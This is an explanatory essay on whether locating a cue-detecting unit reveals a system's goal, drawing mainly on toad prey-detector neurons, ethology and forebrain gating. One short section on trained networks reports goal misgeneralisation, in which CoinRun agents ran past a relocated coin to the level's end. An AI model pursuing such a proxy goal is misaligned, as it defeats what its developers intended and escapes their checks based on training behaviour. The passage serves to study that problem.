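# Whether finding a cue detector locates the goal of an animal or a network

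## Cue detectors, goals and the question between them

Some nerve cells, called feature detectors, respond strongly to one kind of thing in an animal's surroundings and weakly to most others. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, contain units that behave in much the same way. People would most like to know what an animal or a network is trying to achieve, but detectors are often easier to find than goals, so people are tempted to infer the goal from the detector.

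If a small strip of black cardboard moves lengthwise past a common toad (*Bufo bufo*) against a white background, the toad turns towards it, and snaps at it if it is close enough. Neurons in the toad's midbrain, which physiologists label T5.2, fire in a burst just before the turn or the snap. If the same strip moves past with its long side leading, these neurons barely fire and the toad sits still.

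That burst could reflect any of several aims, or none. The toad may want worms, since a strip moving lengthwise looks rather like one. But toads also eat beetles, woodlice, slugs and millipedes, so it may want food in general, or it may want energy and eat only to get it. It may also want nothing, and the strip may set off a snap much as a mouse sets off a mousetrap.

The burst fits all four answers. The toad snaps at cardboard, which is neither a worm nor food. Defenders of the food answer can say that the toad made a mistake, and defenders of the mousetrap answer can say that it had no aim for the cardboard to frustrate. Watching the whole hunt does not settle which answer is right either. The toad turns, approaches, fixates the prey with both eyes and snaps, and at each step the sight of the prey in its new position releases the next movement. If the prey vanishes at the wrong moment,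 the toad may snap at empty air. After a failed snap it may turn towards the prey again, which could be persistence or just the same cue releasing the same movement a second time.

The neuron's usual name doesn't help identify the toad's goal either. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert sums up decades of his group's research on the toad. He prefers to call T5.2 neurons "prey detectors" rather than "worm detectors" because, like the toad, they favour wormlike objects but also respond to others. By "prey" he means the category of moving shapes at which toads turn and snap in his experiments, and he treats the neuron's firing as a measure of how likely an object is to belong to that category. The word "prey" in the name therefore comes from the toad's behaviour and is not separate evidence of what the toad is after.

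### Terms

The table below defines the terms needed to distinguish these possibilities. The definition of a goal is provisional because it leaves open how to show that a system has one.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the toad |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | A feature of the input that tends to go with something that matters to the system | Elongation along the direction of movement tends to go with prey |
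| Cue detector | A neuron or network unit whose activity rises selectively when a given cue is present | A T5.2 neuron fires most for small objects that stretch along their own line of travel |
| Goal | The outcome towards which a system organises its behaviour | Getting food, if the toad has a goal here at all |
| Tuning | Which inputs a detector prefers, and by how much | A T5.2 neuron prefers a lengthwise strip to a broadside one |
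| Gain | How strongly a detector responds overall, whatever its tuning | In an inattentive toad the neuron fires weakly, but still more for the lengthwise strip |
| Gating | Control by another signal over whether a detected cue leads to action | Signals from the forebrain help to determine whether the toad turns towards prey in view |
| Internal state | A condition of the system other than the present cue | Hunger, or readiness to mate |
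| Readout | The connections through which a detector's activity affects action | Axons run from prey-selective neurons to the nerve cells that move the jaw and tongue |

Tuning, gain and gating are easy to confuse. Suppose a toad ignores a passing worm. Its detectors may no longer respond more strongly to worm-shaped objects than to others, which would be a change in tuning. They may be responding weakly to everything, which would be a change in gain. Or they may be firing as usual while another signal blocks the movement, which would be gating. An observer sees the same motionless toad in each case, and only a recording from the brain could distinguish them. Even then the categories can overlap, because a gating signal may work by lowering a detector's gain.

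### Sign stimuli and releasing mechanisms

The idea that a simple cue can set off complicated behaviour is older than the recordings from toads. It comes from ethology, the biological study of behaviour, and in particular from Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that innate behaviour is always a response to only a few features of a situation, even when the animal's sense organs register the rest. Many birds flee from a passing cardboard silhouette if it has a short neck, as a bird of prey does, whatever the shape of its wings and tail. A pike will strike at a shining silvery object pulled through the water. Gulls will sit on many rounded objects that are not eggs.

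Tinbergen called these effective features sign stimuli, though other ethologists call them "key stimuli". He inferred that each unlearned reaction depends on a special mechanism in the central nervous system that responds to its own sign stimulus, and he called this an innate releasing mechanism. A "releaser", in the strict sense that he took from Lorenz, is a structure or movement that evolved to send sign stimuli to other members of the same species. A robin's red breast is a releaser, but the shape of a worm is only a sign stimulus for the toad, because worms did not evolve their shape to attract toads.

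Tinbergen's best-known case is the three-spined stickleback. In spring the male develops a red throat and belly and defends a territory. Tinbergen and his colleagues placed model fish, some red underneath and others a neutral silver, in more than 20 occupied territories. The resident males attacked the red models much more intensely than the silver ones, and the exact shape of the model hardly mattered. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the owner of a territory with a model. A red model appreciably delayed the neighbouring male from moving in, while a silver one had scarcely any effect. Females followed red models but not silver ones.

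Sticklebacks respond to the same cue, a red belly, in several ways. A male attacks it inside his own territory but flees from it outside, and a female may follow it to a nest. Tinbergen did not record from the stickleback's brain, and the fish may have separate detectors for these cases. But if one detector serves them all, someone who found it would know that the fish can recognise a red belly, but not whether it was about to fight, flee or spawn. To predict that, they would also need to know the fish's sex, internal state and location.

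Ethologists usually say that a sign stimulus releases its behaviour only when the animal's motivation is appropriate, and Ewert repeats this condition at the start of his summary. He reports that during the mating season toads have high thresholds both for catching prey and for avoiding predators. The condition matters here because a goal, if there is one, would appear in the account under "motivation", which the sign stimulus and its detector do not supply. The behaviour can also occur without the cue. Lorenz described a hand-raised starling that, with no insect present, moved its gaze as if following one, flew up, snapped and went through the motions of killing its catch.

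The word "innate" has held up less well than the rest of the vocabulary. Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, recounts that Tinbergen's *The Study of Instinct* (1951) treated instinct as a built-in motivational system analogous to a hydraulic device. Critics attacked both the assumption of innateness and the model's implausible physiology, and Tinbergen largely conceded. A strict reading of "innate" causes trouble in the toad's case, because toads that have just left the tadpole stage distinguish prey shapes from other shapes before they have ever hunted, yet experience can later change what an adult toad treats as prey. The term "releasing mechanism" avoids this difficulty and still refers to something real, the machinery between seeing a sign stimulus and acting on it.

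Beer also sets out the four questions that Tinbergen thought a science of behaviour should ask: what causes a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what adaptive function it has, and how it evolved. These distinctions help in assessing the suggestion that the toad is after energy. Snapping supplies energy, and this is a good answer to the question about function, since toads that caught nothing left no descendants. But it could be true even if no part of the toad tracks energy and nothing in its behaviour depends on getting any. A claim about the toad's goal belongs under the question about causes, because it concerns what organises this particular animal's behaviour now.

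### From the eye to the tongue

The toad's releasing mechanism for prey-catching involves six parts of the nervous system. The retina does some early sorting, since its output cells differ in their sensitivity to size, contrast and movement. These cells send signals mainly to the optic tectum and the pretectum. The optic tectum, the roof of the midbrain, contains the T5.2 neurons and a map of the visual field, and it triggers the toad's turning and snapping. When experimenters electrically stimulate one spot on this map, the toad turns towards the matching part of space as though prey were there. The pretectum, just in front of the tectum, responds to large or threatening objects and inhibits the tectum.

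Two parts of the forebrain act on this pair. The striatum, which corresponds to part of the mammalian basal ganglia, helps permit or block a response to prey. The medial pallium, the counterpart of the mammalian hippocampus, is involved in learning. The pathway ends at the motor centres of the hindbrain, whose neurons drive the muscles. Prey-selective neurons in the tectum send axons to the groups of cells that move the jaw and tongue.

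This last connection is the readout, and it deserves as much attention as the detector. If a toad's T5.2 neurons were tuned as usual but their axons ran to the muscles for jumping backwards, the toad would recognise prey as well as any other but would flee from worms.

### Why the question arises for trained networks

A trained network gets its abilities through automatic adjustments to the strengths of its internal connections, and nobody writes down its aims line by line. Its developers judge it by its behaviour during training, but two different aims can produce the same behaviour there if what the developers wanted always appeared together with something else. In a new setting where the two are separated, the network may skilfully pursue the wrong one. For example, agents trained on the platform game CoinRun with the coin at the end of the level ran skilfully past the coin to the end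 once researchers had moved it. Good behaviour in training cannot rule this out, so researchers also look inside networks for signs of what they pursue. If they find a unit that responds to coins, they may be tempted to conclude that they have found the network's goal, just as a physiologist who finds a neuron that responds to worms may be tempted to conclude that it reveals the animal's goal.

### The inference

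Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A unit in the system detects X.
2. The unit's activity precedes or triggers the behaviour.
3. Therefore, the system's goal is X.

The second premise covers two claims, one stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that a neuron fires before a snap, which is a correlation and might arise because something else drives both. The claim that the neuron's firing triggers the snap is causal, so supporting it requires an intervention.

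The toad meets the premises about as well as any animal does. Ewert asks five questions about a neuron that may help the toad recognise prey. Does it respond best to the stimulus that releases the behaviour? Does its firing correlate with the behaviour in a freely moving toad? Does the firing change when the toad is inattentive? Does electrically stimulating the area that contains such neurons release the behaviour? If an experimenter alters the neuron's selectivity, does the toad's selectivity change to match? For T5.2 neurons he answers yes to all five. This evidence is limited, because an electrode stimulates a patch of tissue rather than one cell, and Ewert himself thinks that a single prey-selective neuron is probably not enough to set off a capture. He still concludes that these neurons are significant components of a system for detecting prey. This conclusion is about recognition,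 and none of the five questions concerns what the toad does if its snap brings no food.

The premises alone do not establish a goal, and the toad's brain provides a counterexample. Neurons in the pretectum respond to large moving objects, and electrically stimulating that region makes the toad avoid or flee from something that is not there. Both premises hold about as well for predators as they do for prey, but nobody would conclude that predators are the toad's goal.

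Restricting the argument to behaviour that brings the animal closer to X would deal with the predators, but we would then be inferring the direction of the goal from the observed approach, not from the detector. The restriction is also too weak. A male stickleback that attacks a red belly swims towards it, and a successful attack drives the red belly away.

Another gap in the argument is that X tends to change meaning between the first line and the last. The experiments show that T5.2 neurons respond to small objects elongated along their direction of movement. If X keeps that meaning throughout, the conclusion is that the toad's goal is to be near small elongated moving objects, which few people would accept without more evidence. If X becomes "worms" or "food" in the conclusion, the argument also relies on a link between the cue and what usually accompanies it. That link holds in a wood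 at dusk, where most small things that crawl lengthwise are edible, but not in a laboratory where the moving objects are cardboard. The link between a coin and the end of a level likewise holds only where the levels are built that way.

Knowing a toad's detectors still helps narrow down what could be guiding it, because a toad cannot hunt by a distinction that none of its senses can make. But its goal could still be worms, food or energy, or it may have no goal at all. To choose between these possibilities, one has to change something other than the cue, such as the toad's hunger or what it gets for snapping, and see whether the behaviour changes.

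## How the toad's prey detector works

### The bug detector in the retina

Physiologists first looked for a prey detector in the eye. The retina's output cells, called retinal ganglion cells, each respond only to stimuli in one small patch of the visual field, the cell's receptive field. After recording from these cells in frogs, Horace Barlow suggested in 1953 that one type acts as a fly detector. Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues proposed something similar in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) about a type that responds to small, dark, moving objects. If these proposals were right, the retina would already have separated bugs from everything else, and the brain would need to do little more than aim the tongue.

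Ewert credits Otto-Joachim Grüsser and Ursula Grüsser-Cornehls with refuting this idea. They measured in detail how the four classes of ganglion cell respond and found that none was specific to prey. The same was true in toads. A ganglion cell of class R2 or R3 fires moderately when a ground beetle walks across its receptive field. It fires more strongly when an experimenter moves the same beetle sideways, with its long axis perpendicular to its path, although a toad ignores or avoids a beetle that moves like this. These cells therefore can't be what separates prey from other things.

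Ganglion cells also respond to the visual angle an object covers rather than its real size, so their response to a beetle changes as the toad walks up to it. A disc 10 mm wide covers about 6 degrees of a toad's visual field from 95 mm away, and about 20 degrees from 25 mm. The toad itself responds to real size, and still snaps at the disc from close up. Neurons in the optic tectum of a freely moving toad also respond to real size. Some process between the retina and these tectal responses must correct for distance, but physiologists have not yet found out how.

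### Cardboard prey

To find prey-selective cells deeper in the brain, Ewert first needed an exact description of what a toad treats as prey. He placed a toad in a cylindrical glass vessel and moved a piece of black cardboard around the toad at constant speed against a white background. A toad that takes the cardboard for prey repeatedly turns after it, so the number of turns in a fixed period, such as a minute, measures how preylike the shape is to the toad.

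Three series of tests started from a small square with sides of 2.5 mm and enlarged it in steps, up to 40 mm.

| Change to the square | Effect on turning |
|---|---|
| Longer along its path, with the other side constant | Toads turned more often as the strip grew, up to a limit |
| Longer across its path, with the other side constant | Toads turned less and less, and soon hardly at all |
| Larger in both directions, so still a square | Toads turned most often at about 10 mm, then less often, and they avoided large squares |

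The toad does not rely on proportions alone. Its turning rises and then falls as squares get larger, although every square has the same ratio of length to height. Extension across the path does more than extension along it to separate prey from other things. Even a good lengthwise strip loses much of its effect if the experimenter adds upright pieces to it.

The toad judges both dimensions relative to the direction of movement, so a horizontal strip moving straight up counts as broadside, and a millipede climbing a blade of grass still counts as prey. Moving a broadside strip slowly or in jerks does not make the toad treat it as prey.

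The toad aims using a simpler cue, the edge where a moving strip turns a light patch dark. It snaps at the leading end of a black strip on a white background, which in a real worm would usually be the head. If the experimenter reverses the colours, the toad snaps at the trailing end of the white strip and usually misses. The rule works well for dark prey on a light background, but the toad will usually miss a pale worm on dark soil. T5.2 neurons show the same preference for one end of the strip.

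### From ganglion cells to T5.2 neurons

The circuit that produces this selectivity begins with three classes of ganglion cell, which differ mainly in the size of their receptive fields. The excitatory centre of the field is about 4 degrees wide in class R2, 8 in R3 and 12 to 15 in R4. A surrounding zone inhibits the cell, so each class responds best to objects about as large as its centre. In Ewert's model, signals from these classes then take two routes, one through the tectum and one through the pretectum.

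On the tectal route, signals from R2 and R3 cells reach T5.1 neurons, which respond to small and medium-sized objects and prefer those that extend along their path. Neighbouring tectal cells also excite one another, which may be why a longer strip produces a stronger response. On the pretectal route, signals from R3 and R4 cells reach TH3 neurons, which respond to large objects and prefer those that extend across their path. T5.1 neurons excite T5.2 neurons, while TH3 neurons inhibit them.

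As a first approximation, the firing of a T5.2 neuron is

max(0, *E* − *I*),

where *E* is the excitation from T5.1 neurons and *I* is the inhibition from TH3 neurons. The real interaction is not a simple subtraction, but the approximation accounts for the main results with cardboard. A strip moving lengthwise produces a large *E* and a small *I*, so the T5.2 neuron fires. Turning the strip broadside makes *I* large and the neuron falls almost silent. With squares, both quantities grow, and beyond a certain size the inhibition catches up with the excitation. This is why the best square is neither the smallest nor the largest.

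The model also explains why the direction of movement makes no difference. The receptive fields of T5.2 and TH3 neurons are roughly round, so they favour no direction. The two strips differ in timing, because a lengthwise strip covers a few points for a long time, while a broadside strip covers many points briefly. The toad needs far fewer cells than a monkey's visual cortex, which handles orientation with elongated receptive fields and so requires separate cells for each orientation.

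Neither *E* nor *I* depends on whether the object is edible. The amount of inhibition can change, however, because the striatum in the forebrain acts on the pretectum. A toad that learns to feed from a person's hand may also come to inhibit its tectum less.

### Recordings from freely moving toads

Many of the early recordings came from toads paralysed with a drug. This kept the electrode steady, but a paralysed toad cannot show whether it would have snapped. Ewert's group later attached a miniature electrode holder to the toad's skull and recorded from single neurons while the animal hunted. Schürg-Pfeiffer, Spreckelsen and Ewert published such recordings in 1993.

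In one test, a strip measuring 2.5 by 20 mm moved lengthwise past a T5.2 neuron whose receptive field lay at the side of the toad's view. The neuron's firing rate rose steeply, and the toad began to turn shortly after the peak. The neuron kept firing moderately during the turn. Ewert reports that another T5.2 neuron, whose receptive field lay straight ahead, fired briskly just before the toad snapped and stopped as the snap began. A few spikes afterwards showed that the electrode was still in contact with the cell. A strip of the same size moving broadside produced only one or two impulses.

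The researchers then used a second electrode to destroy tissue in the pretectum on the same side of the brain as the recorded neuron. The neuron now fired strongly at the broadside strip, and the toad turned towards it. The neuron's receptive field had also grown, and it fired even when nothing was moving. Toads with such damage try to catch anything that moves, including their own hind feet, and no longer flee from large objects. Their selectivity partly returned after five days, but was still incomplete ten days later.

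This is the best evidence that the model is right about inhibition, because the researchers intervened and saw both the neuron's responses and the toad's behavior change. Kainic acid, which kills nerve cells but spares passing axons, has the same effects as the electric current. This suggests that the effects don't come from cutting axons that only pass through the pretectum.

The experiment is less decisive about the role of T5.2 neurons. Losing the pretectum strengthens responses across the tectum, including those of T5.1 neurons, and leaves the toad unable to judge distance. The toad's indiscriminate snapping could therefore come from its T5.2 neurons, other tectal cells, or several cell types together.

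An experiment on fire-bellied toads tested the effect of adding inhibition. Cells in the pretectum release neuropeptide Y into the tectum, where it weakens signals from the eye. Researchers placed a gel pad soaked in neuropeptide Y on one half of the tectum and a pad soaked in salt solution on the other. The toads ignored a wormlike strip when it passed through the part of the visual field served by the half given neuropeptide Y, but tried to catch it when it passed through the other part.

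### Stimulating the tectum

Electrically stimulating a toad's tectum can make it turn or snap as if at prey when none is present. The toad snaps when the electrode is in the region that represents the space directly in front of the toad and within its reach. If the tectum is removed, the toad no longer turns towards prey.

These experiments show that signals from the tectum can start the movements, and two other methods show that prey-selective cells have the connections to send them. In the first, researchers applied the enzyme horseradish peroxidase to the hindbrain centres that control the jaw and tongue. Axons take up this enzyme and carry it back to their cell bodies, so the stained cells in the snapping region must have axons that reach those centres. In the second, researchers stimulated the hindbrain electrically and recorded from tectal neurons. An impulse that starts partway along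 an axon travels back to the cell body unless it meets an impulse coming the other way, in which case both disappear. Impulses from the hindbrain collided in this way with impulses that a neuron produced in response to a visual stimulus, which shows that the neuron responding to the stimulus was the one whose axon had been stimulated.

### Recorded and inferred links

Experimenters have tested some connections in the circuit directly. Others are there because the model needs them or because they fit the cells' responses.

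| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Retina to tectum | Electrodes pick up ganglion-cell impulses where the axons end in the tectum | Recorded |
| TH3 neurons to tectum | Impulses started in the tectum travel back to TH3 neurons | Recorded |
| TH3 neurons to T5.2 neurons in particular | T5.2 neurons lose their selectivity after damage to the pretectum | Inferred |
| T5.1 neurons to T5.2 neurons | The responses of the two types fit the model | Inferred |
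| T5.2 neurons to hindbrain | Enzyme tracing and collisions between impulses | Recorded |
| Hindbrain input to a coordinated snap | Signals seem to pass through at least one further cell before they reach the motor neurons | Largely unknown |

Much of this evidence comes from one laboratory. *Original Papers on Toad Vision*, the Ewert group's list of its publications, includes seven works on single neurons in freely moving toads, all by Ewert, his co-workers or a doctoral student in his department. Other groups may have made such recordings too, since the list covers only this group's papers. But the central results on T5.2 neurons, including the effects of pretectal damage, come from this group, and independent repetitions would make them more secure.

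In 2007, Kang and Li recorded from inside tectal cells in bullfrogs and found that stimulating the pretectum inhibited about 98 per cent of the cells. This supports the claim that the pretectum inhibits the tectum, though it doesn't show that the inhibition creates a preference for worms.

Dicke and Roth, who worked on salamanders, disagreed about where the toad combines the features of an object. They argued in 1994 that three types of tectal cell each take their main input from one class of ganglion cell. One type would carry information about size and contrast, another about movement and a third about changes in overall light. The three signals would travel separately to the hindbrain and combine only there. Dicke and Roth pointed out that the three types differ in shape, send their axons along different routes and branch in different layers of the tectum. If this holds for toads too,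 recognition happens after the T5.2 neurons and outside the tectum.

Recordings from toads count against this view. Every toad neuron known to run from the tectum to the hindbrain carries information about size, contrast and movement together. Some tectal cells in frogs and toads also have branches that cross several layers, so they can collect signals from more than one class of ganglion cell. Salamanders may be organised differently, but direct recordings from the common toad are better evidence about that species than an argument from another group of amphibians.

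### Command neurons and combinations of cells

The best case for concentrating on T5.2 neurons is that they pass all five of Ewert's tests for a feature-selective neuron. He takes this as evidence that recognition depends on convergence, in which signals about different features come together on particular cells, which pass the result to the motor centres. The alternative is that recognition depends on a pattern of firing across a huge number of neurons, with no one type of cell representing prey.

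Passing these tests does not make a T5.2 neuron a command neuron, a cell that can set off a whole behaviour. Kupfermann and Weiss proposed strict criteria for command neurons in 1978. The neuron must fire in its normal way when the behaviour occurs, removing it must abolish the behaviour (necessity), and making it fire in that same way must produce the behaviour (sufficiency).

T5.2 neurons meet the first criterion, but the experiments on toads don't settle whether they meet the other two. Removing the tectum removes T5.2 neurons along with every other type of tectal cell, and electrical stimulation is not selective enough either. The standard is hard to apply even to much larger cells. The references published with Ehret's *Networks with evolutionary potential* (1987), a commentary on the toad research, include a paper on whether the Mauthner cell, a giant neuron that helps start a fish's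 escape, meets the standard.

Ewert does not claim that T5.2 neurons give the command on their own. A T5.2 neuron's receptive field is about 25 degrees wide, far too wide to aim a tongue, so he thinks the toad locates prey with a group of neurons whose fields overlap. He proposes that different combinations of cell types select different movements, and he calls these combinations sensorimotor codes. In the version of these codes below, T5.2 neurons contribute the category "prey" each time, and other cells contribute the prey's position.

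| Movement | Cells active together with T5.2 neurons | Position of the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | T5.1 and T4 | Off to one side |
| Approach | T1.1 and T2.2 | In front, but far away |
| Fixate with both eyes | T1.2 | In front, at short range |
| Snap | T1.3 and T3 | Within striking distance |

The codes are a hypothesis. Many of these cell types send axons to the hindbrain, but researchers have not shown that the hindbrain responds to exactly these combinations. If the hypothesis is right, someone who recorded only from T5.2 neurons could tell that the toad had classified something as prey, but would need to know what other cells were doing to predict its next movement. A cell type can also serve more than one behaviour. T5.1 neurons help to pick out prey, and some may also help a male recognise a mate.

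### The motor hypothesis

Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls, whose measurements had been evidence against the retinal bug detector, also searched the frog's tectum. They found neurons with complex responses, but none that seemed suited to recognising prey, and concluded that a frog does not recognise what it sees before it reacts. This view became known as the motor hypothesis. It holds that the animal's own capture movements are part of what makes an object prey to it, and that no earlier stage of recognition exists for a detector to carry out.

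Ewert attributes his different result partly to his choice of animal. The common toad distinguishes lengthwise from broadside strips more sharply than the other species his group tested, and water frogs do so least, so prey-selective neurons should be easier to find in the toad. He also makes two arguments against the hypothesis itself. First, toads are as selective when they turn as when they snap. Turning is the first movement in the sequence, so the toad must have told prey from non-prey before making the other movements. Second, T5.2 neurons fire before the movement, and those that fire before a snap stop during it.

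These arguments show that a toad can recognise prey without completing a capture. They are weaker evidence against the suggestion that T5.2 neurons are motor cells, because a cell that triggered a turn would also fire just before it. In the paralysed toads, T5.2 neurons still respond differently to lengthwise and broadside strips, so the difference does not depend on feedback from movement. But the drug acts on the muscles, so a paralysed toad's brain might still send the motor command to turn.

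Toads that are free to move but don't try to catch anything provide a better test. T5.2 neurons fire weakly in inattentive toads, as they do in sated ones, and Ewert reports that the steep rise in firing that normally comes before a turn is missing. Yet the neurons still respond more strongly to the lengthwise strip. They can therefore be selective for preylike shapes even when the toad doesn't turn, as we would expect if they help it recognise prey rather than only trigger a turn.

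## How the forebrain permits or blocks the response

A toad whose prey detectors are still selective may sit still while a worm crawls past because it is inattentive. Ewert attributes the difference between an attentive toad and an inattentive one to the caudal ventral striatum, the rear lower part of the striatum. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that it belongs to a loop of four connections:

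1. The optic tectum excites the lateral anterior nucleus of the thalamus, a relay between the midbrain and the forebrain.
2. The lateral anterior nucleus excites the caudal ventral striatum.
3. The caudal ventral striatum inhibits the pretectum.
4. The pretectum inhibits the optic tectum.

### Two inhibitions in series

In this loop the striatum inhibits the pretectum, which then inhibits the tectum less, so the tectum's response to prey grows. Physiologists call this disinhibition. Because the two inhibitions cancel, the loop produces positive feedback, so a response to prey in the tectum tends to strengthen itself.

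The earlier approximation for a T5.2 neuron's firing, max(0, *E* − *I*), can include the striatum. Let *V* be the excitation that reaches the pretectum from the eye, and *S* the inhibition that reaches it from the striatum. The pretectum's inhibition of the neuron is then *I* = max(0, *V* − *S*), and the neuron's firing is

max(0, *E* − max(0, *V* − *S*)).

The table below shows an example with invented numbers. *S* is 0 when the striatum is quiet and 6 when it is active. Here, the toad turns only if the firing reaches 3.

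| Object in view | *E* | *V* | Firing, striatum quiet | Firing, striatum active | Firing, pretectum destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthwise strip | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Broadside strip | 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing moving | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron responds to the lengthwise strip when the striatum is quiet, but too weakly to make the toad turn. When the striatum is active, the toad turns towards that strip but still ignores the broadside one. The striatum has no effect when nothing is moving, because it can only reduce the inhibition *I*, and there is no *E* for *I* to hold back. Destroying the pretectum makes the toad turn towards both strips.

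The formula must leave out at least one source of excitation in real neurons, because after pretectal damage a T5.2 neuron fires even when nothing is moving. The striatum's effect must be limited for the toad to stay selective. If *S* rose to 14, the toad would chase the broadside strip as though it had no pretectum.

The feedback might explain why a T5.2 neuron's firing climbs steeply before an attentive toad turns, and why the climb is missing in an inattentive one. Recordings from T5.2 neurons alone can't confirm this, since the climb could also come from the tectum's own connections.

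### Evidence for the connections

Recordings and lesion studies provide good evidence that the pretectum inhibits the tectum, but the evidence for the rest of the loop is more mixed.

In *A forebrain visual projection in the frog*, Gruberg and Ambros (1974) used a stain for degenerating fibres to trace a pathway from the thalamus to the forebrain of the leopard frog. With microelectrodes, they also found that visual stimuli drive cells in the region that receives these fibres. Laberge and colleagues (2008) describe two such parallel pathways in amphibians, one mainly to the striatum and the other to the pallium, the septum and parts of the amygdala.

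Laberge and Roth (2007), in *Organization of the Sensory Input to the Telencephalon in the Fire-Bellied Toad*, measured how quickly visual signals reach the forebrain by electrically stimulating the optic nerve in isolated toad brains kept alive in a bath. On the side of the brain opposite the stimulated nerve, a response appeared in the dorsal striatopallidum, which includes part of the striatum, after about 53 milliseconds on average. At that speed the striatum could influence a toad's response to a worm while the worm is still in view.

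Laberge and Roth trace the striatum's thalamic input to the posterior part of the dorsal thalamus, whereas Ewert's loop runs through the lateral anterior nucleus. The species may differ, or the two research groups may divide up the thalamus differently. More importantly, the loop requires visual signals to reach the striatum through the tectum, but they could bypass it because the eye also sends signals directly to the thalamus.

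In *Responses of single neurons in the toad's caudal ventral striatum*, Buxbaum-Conradi and Ewert (1999) recorded from striatal cells while objects moved in the toad's view. They also used backward-travelling impulses to test where these cells send their axons.

The connection from the striatum to the pretectum matters most, because the hypothesis fails if it is not inhibitory. In *Forebrain-mediated control of visually guided prey-catching in toads* (1991), experimenters recorded from inside pretectal cells while electrically stimulating either the caudal ventral striatum or the lateral forebrain bundle, the tract through which striatal axons reach the pretectum. Some cells showed pure inhibition after 2 to 3 milliseconds, a delay short enough to suggest a direct connection. But a relatively large number were first excited and then inhibited. Ewert, Matsumoto and colleagues describe the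 same mixture in similar experiments in *Striato-Pretecto-Tectal Connections*. The fastest response to stimulation of the striatum itself was inhibitory and took 2 milliseconds. They also found signs of a slower, indirect route, probably through the entopeduncular nucleus.

Stimulating the striatum gives better evidence than stimulating the bundle, because the bundle also carries fibres from the thalamus up to the striatum, and a pulse there could affect the pretectum by another path. The excited cells complicate the interpretation further, since a pretectal cell that fires more, even briefly, may inhibit the tectum more. Disinhibition also requires the striatum to inhibit the same pretectal cells that inhibit the tectum, and an inhibitory potential in a pretectal cell cannot show that the cell inhibits the tectum. Ewert and colleagues claim only that their results are consistent with disinhibition,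 which seems about right.

### Toads and frogs without a striatum

A toad with a destroyed striatum ignores prey. Frogs and toads also stop catching prey if they lose the whole telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that contains the striatum and the pallium. *Forebrain-mediated control of visually guided prey-catching in toads* describes how a further lesion in the pretectum brings prey-catching back in an overexcited form.

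This second lesion restores a behaviour by removing more tissue. If the telencephalon supplied the command to turn or snap, an animal without one could not recover by also losing its pretectum. The tectum and hindbrain must therefore be able to produce the movements by themselves.

However, the double lesion does not prove that the striatum normally acts through the pretectum. Destroying the pretectum makes the tectum more excitable whatever the striatum does, and this could make up for the loss of help from the striatum that used to arrive by another path. *Selective attention without a neocortex* (Krauzlis, Bogadhi and colleagues, 2017) describes one candidate, a second route from the striatum to the tectum through a midbrain nucleus that may correspond to part of the substantia nigra in mammals. The striatum could well use both routes.

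Lesions on one side of the brain allow a finer comparison, because the other half of the visual field serves as a control. Patton and Grobstein (1998), in *The effects of telencephalic lesions on visually mediated prey orienting behavior*, removed one lobe of the telencephalon from leopard frogs and compared the effects with those of removing one lobe of the tectum. They presented prey at various places in the visual field and measured how often the frogs responded and how long each response took to begin.

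Both operations had their largest effect in the part of the visual field that only the opposite eye sees. Where both eyes see, the frogs still responded, but less often. Because losing half the telencephalon had such similar effects to losing half the tectum, Patton and Grobstein concluded that each telencephalic lobe mainly facilitates the tectum on its own side. This is consistent with the loop, but also with a simple excitatory connection.

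Patton and Grobstein also found that wherever frogs responded less often, they responded more slowly. This held for both normal frogs and those with lesions. A gate that was either open or shut would reduce the number of responses without delaying the rest. The gradual slowing suggests that the forebrain instead changes how readily the tectum reaches the point of starting a movement. They say that no existing model of the circuit obviously predicts this relationship. They doubt that delays along axons and at synapses can explain it, and suspect that it arises from how large groups of interacting neurons respond to a disturbance.

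A companion study by the same pair narrowed down which part of the telencephalon is responsible. Krauzlis and colleagues report that lesions restricted to the caudal striatum impaired orienting as severely as removing the whole lobe, while removing the entire dorsal pallium had little effect. They also report that intact salamanders readily choose between two prey items, but after striatal lesions they almost never turn to either unless one is especially conspicuous. A strong enough stimulus can evidently trigger orienting without the striatum.

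### Permission and triggering

When Ewert and his co-workers stimulated the caudal ventral striatum of an inattentive toad, the toad responded to prey that it would otherwise have ignored. With no prey in view, the toad did nothing. Stimulating the tectum, however, makes a toad turn or snap even when there is nothing to catch.

Activity in the striatum therefore makes a response possible or more likely, but the response still needs a visual signal, which also determines where the toad aims. Activity in the tectum can start the movement and direct it to a particular place. Ewert makes a similar distinction between pathways that lead from stimulus to movement and loops through the forebrain that adjust the response.

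If Ewert's loop is right, the tectum's own activity helps to open the gate, so the forebrain's "permission" depends partly on the signal being gated. The word may therefore mislead if it suggests an authority in the forebrain that considers the prey and decides whether to pursue it. Laberge and Roth found that some neurons in the dorsal striatopallidum of fire-bellied toads respond to more than one sense, so what a toad hears or feels could also affect its readiness to respond to what it sees.

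Stimulating a toad's tectum with an electrode is enough to produce hunting movements, such as snapping at empty air. This shows that the electrode has reached the machinery for snapping, but not that the toad's goal is in the tectum. We would expect the same result whether the toad normally hunts to obtain food or snaps automatically when triggered.

The striatum is more likely to control responsiveness in general than to represent food as something to obtain. A toad without a striatum behaves as if it no longer cared about prey, but one-sided lesions make it doubtful that the animal has simply lost its appetite, since a frog can neglect prey on its left and still catch it on its right. The striatum is not specific to food either. Krauzlis and colleagues describe female frogs that ignored calling males after striatal lesions, although they could still locate sounds. They also describe aquatic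 frogs that find prey by sensing movements in the water, and that neglected one side of the body after a lesion in the opposite caudal striatum.

A goal might instead belong to the whole system, with the striatum and tectum each helping to achieve it. The loop is compatible with this but does not require it, since a mousetrap with a safety catch has no goal, yet it also has one part that permits the response and another that triggers it.

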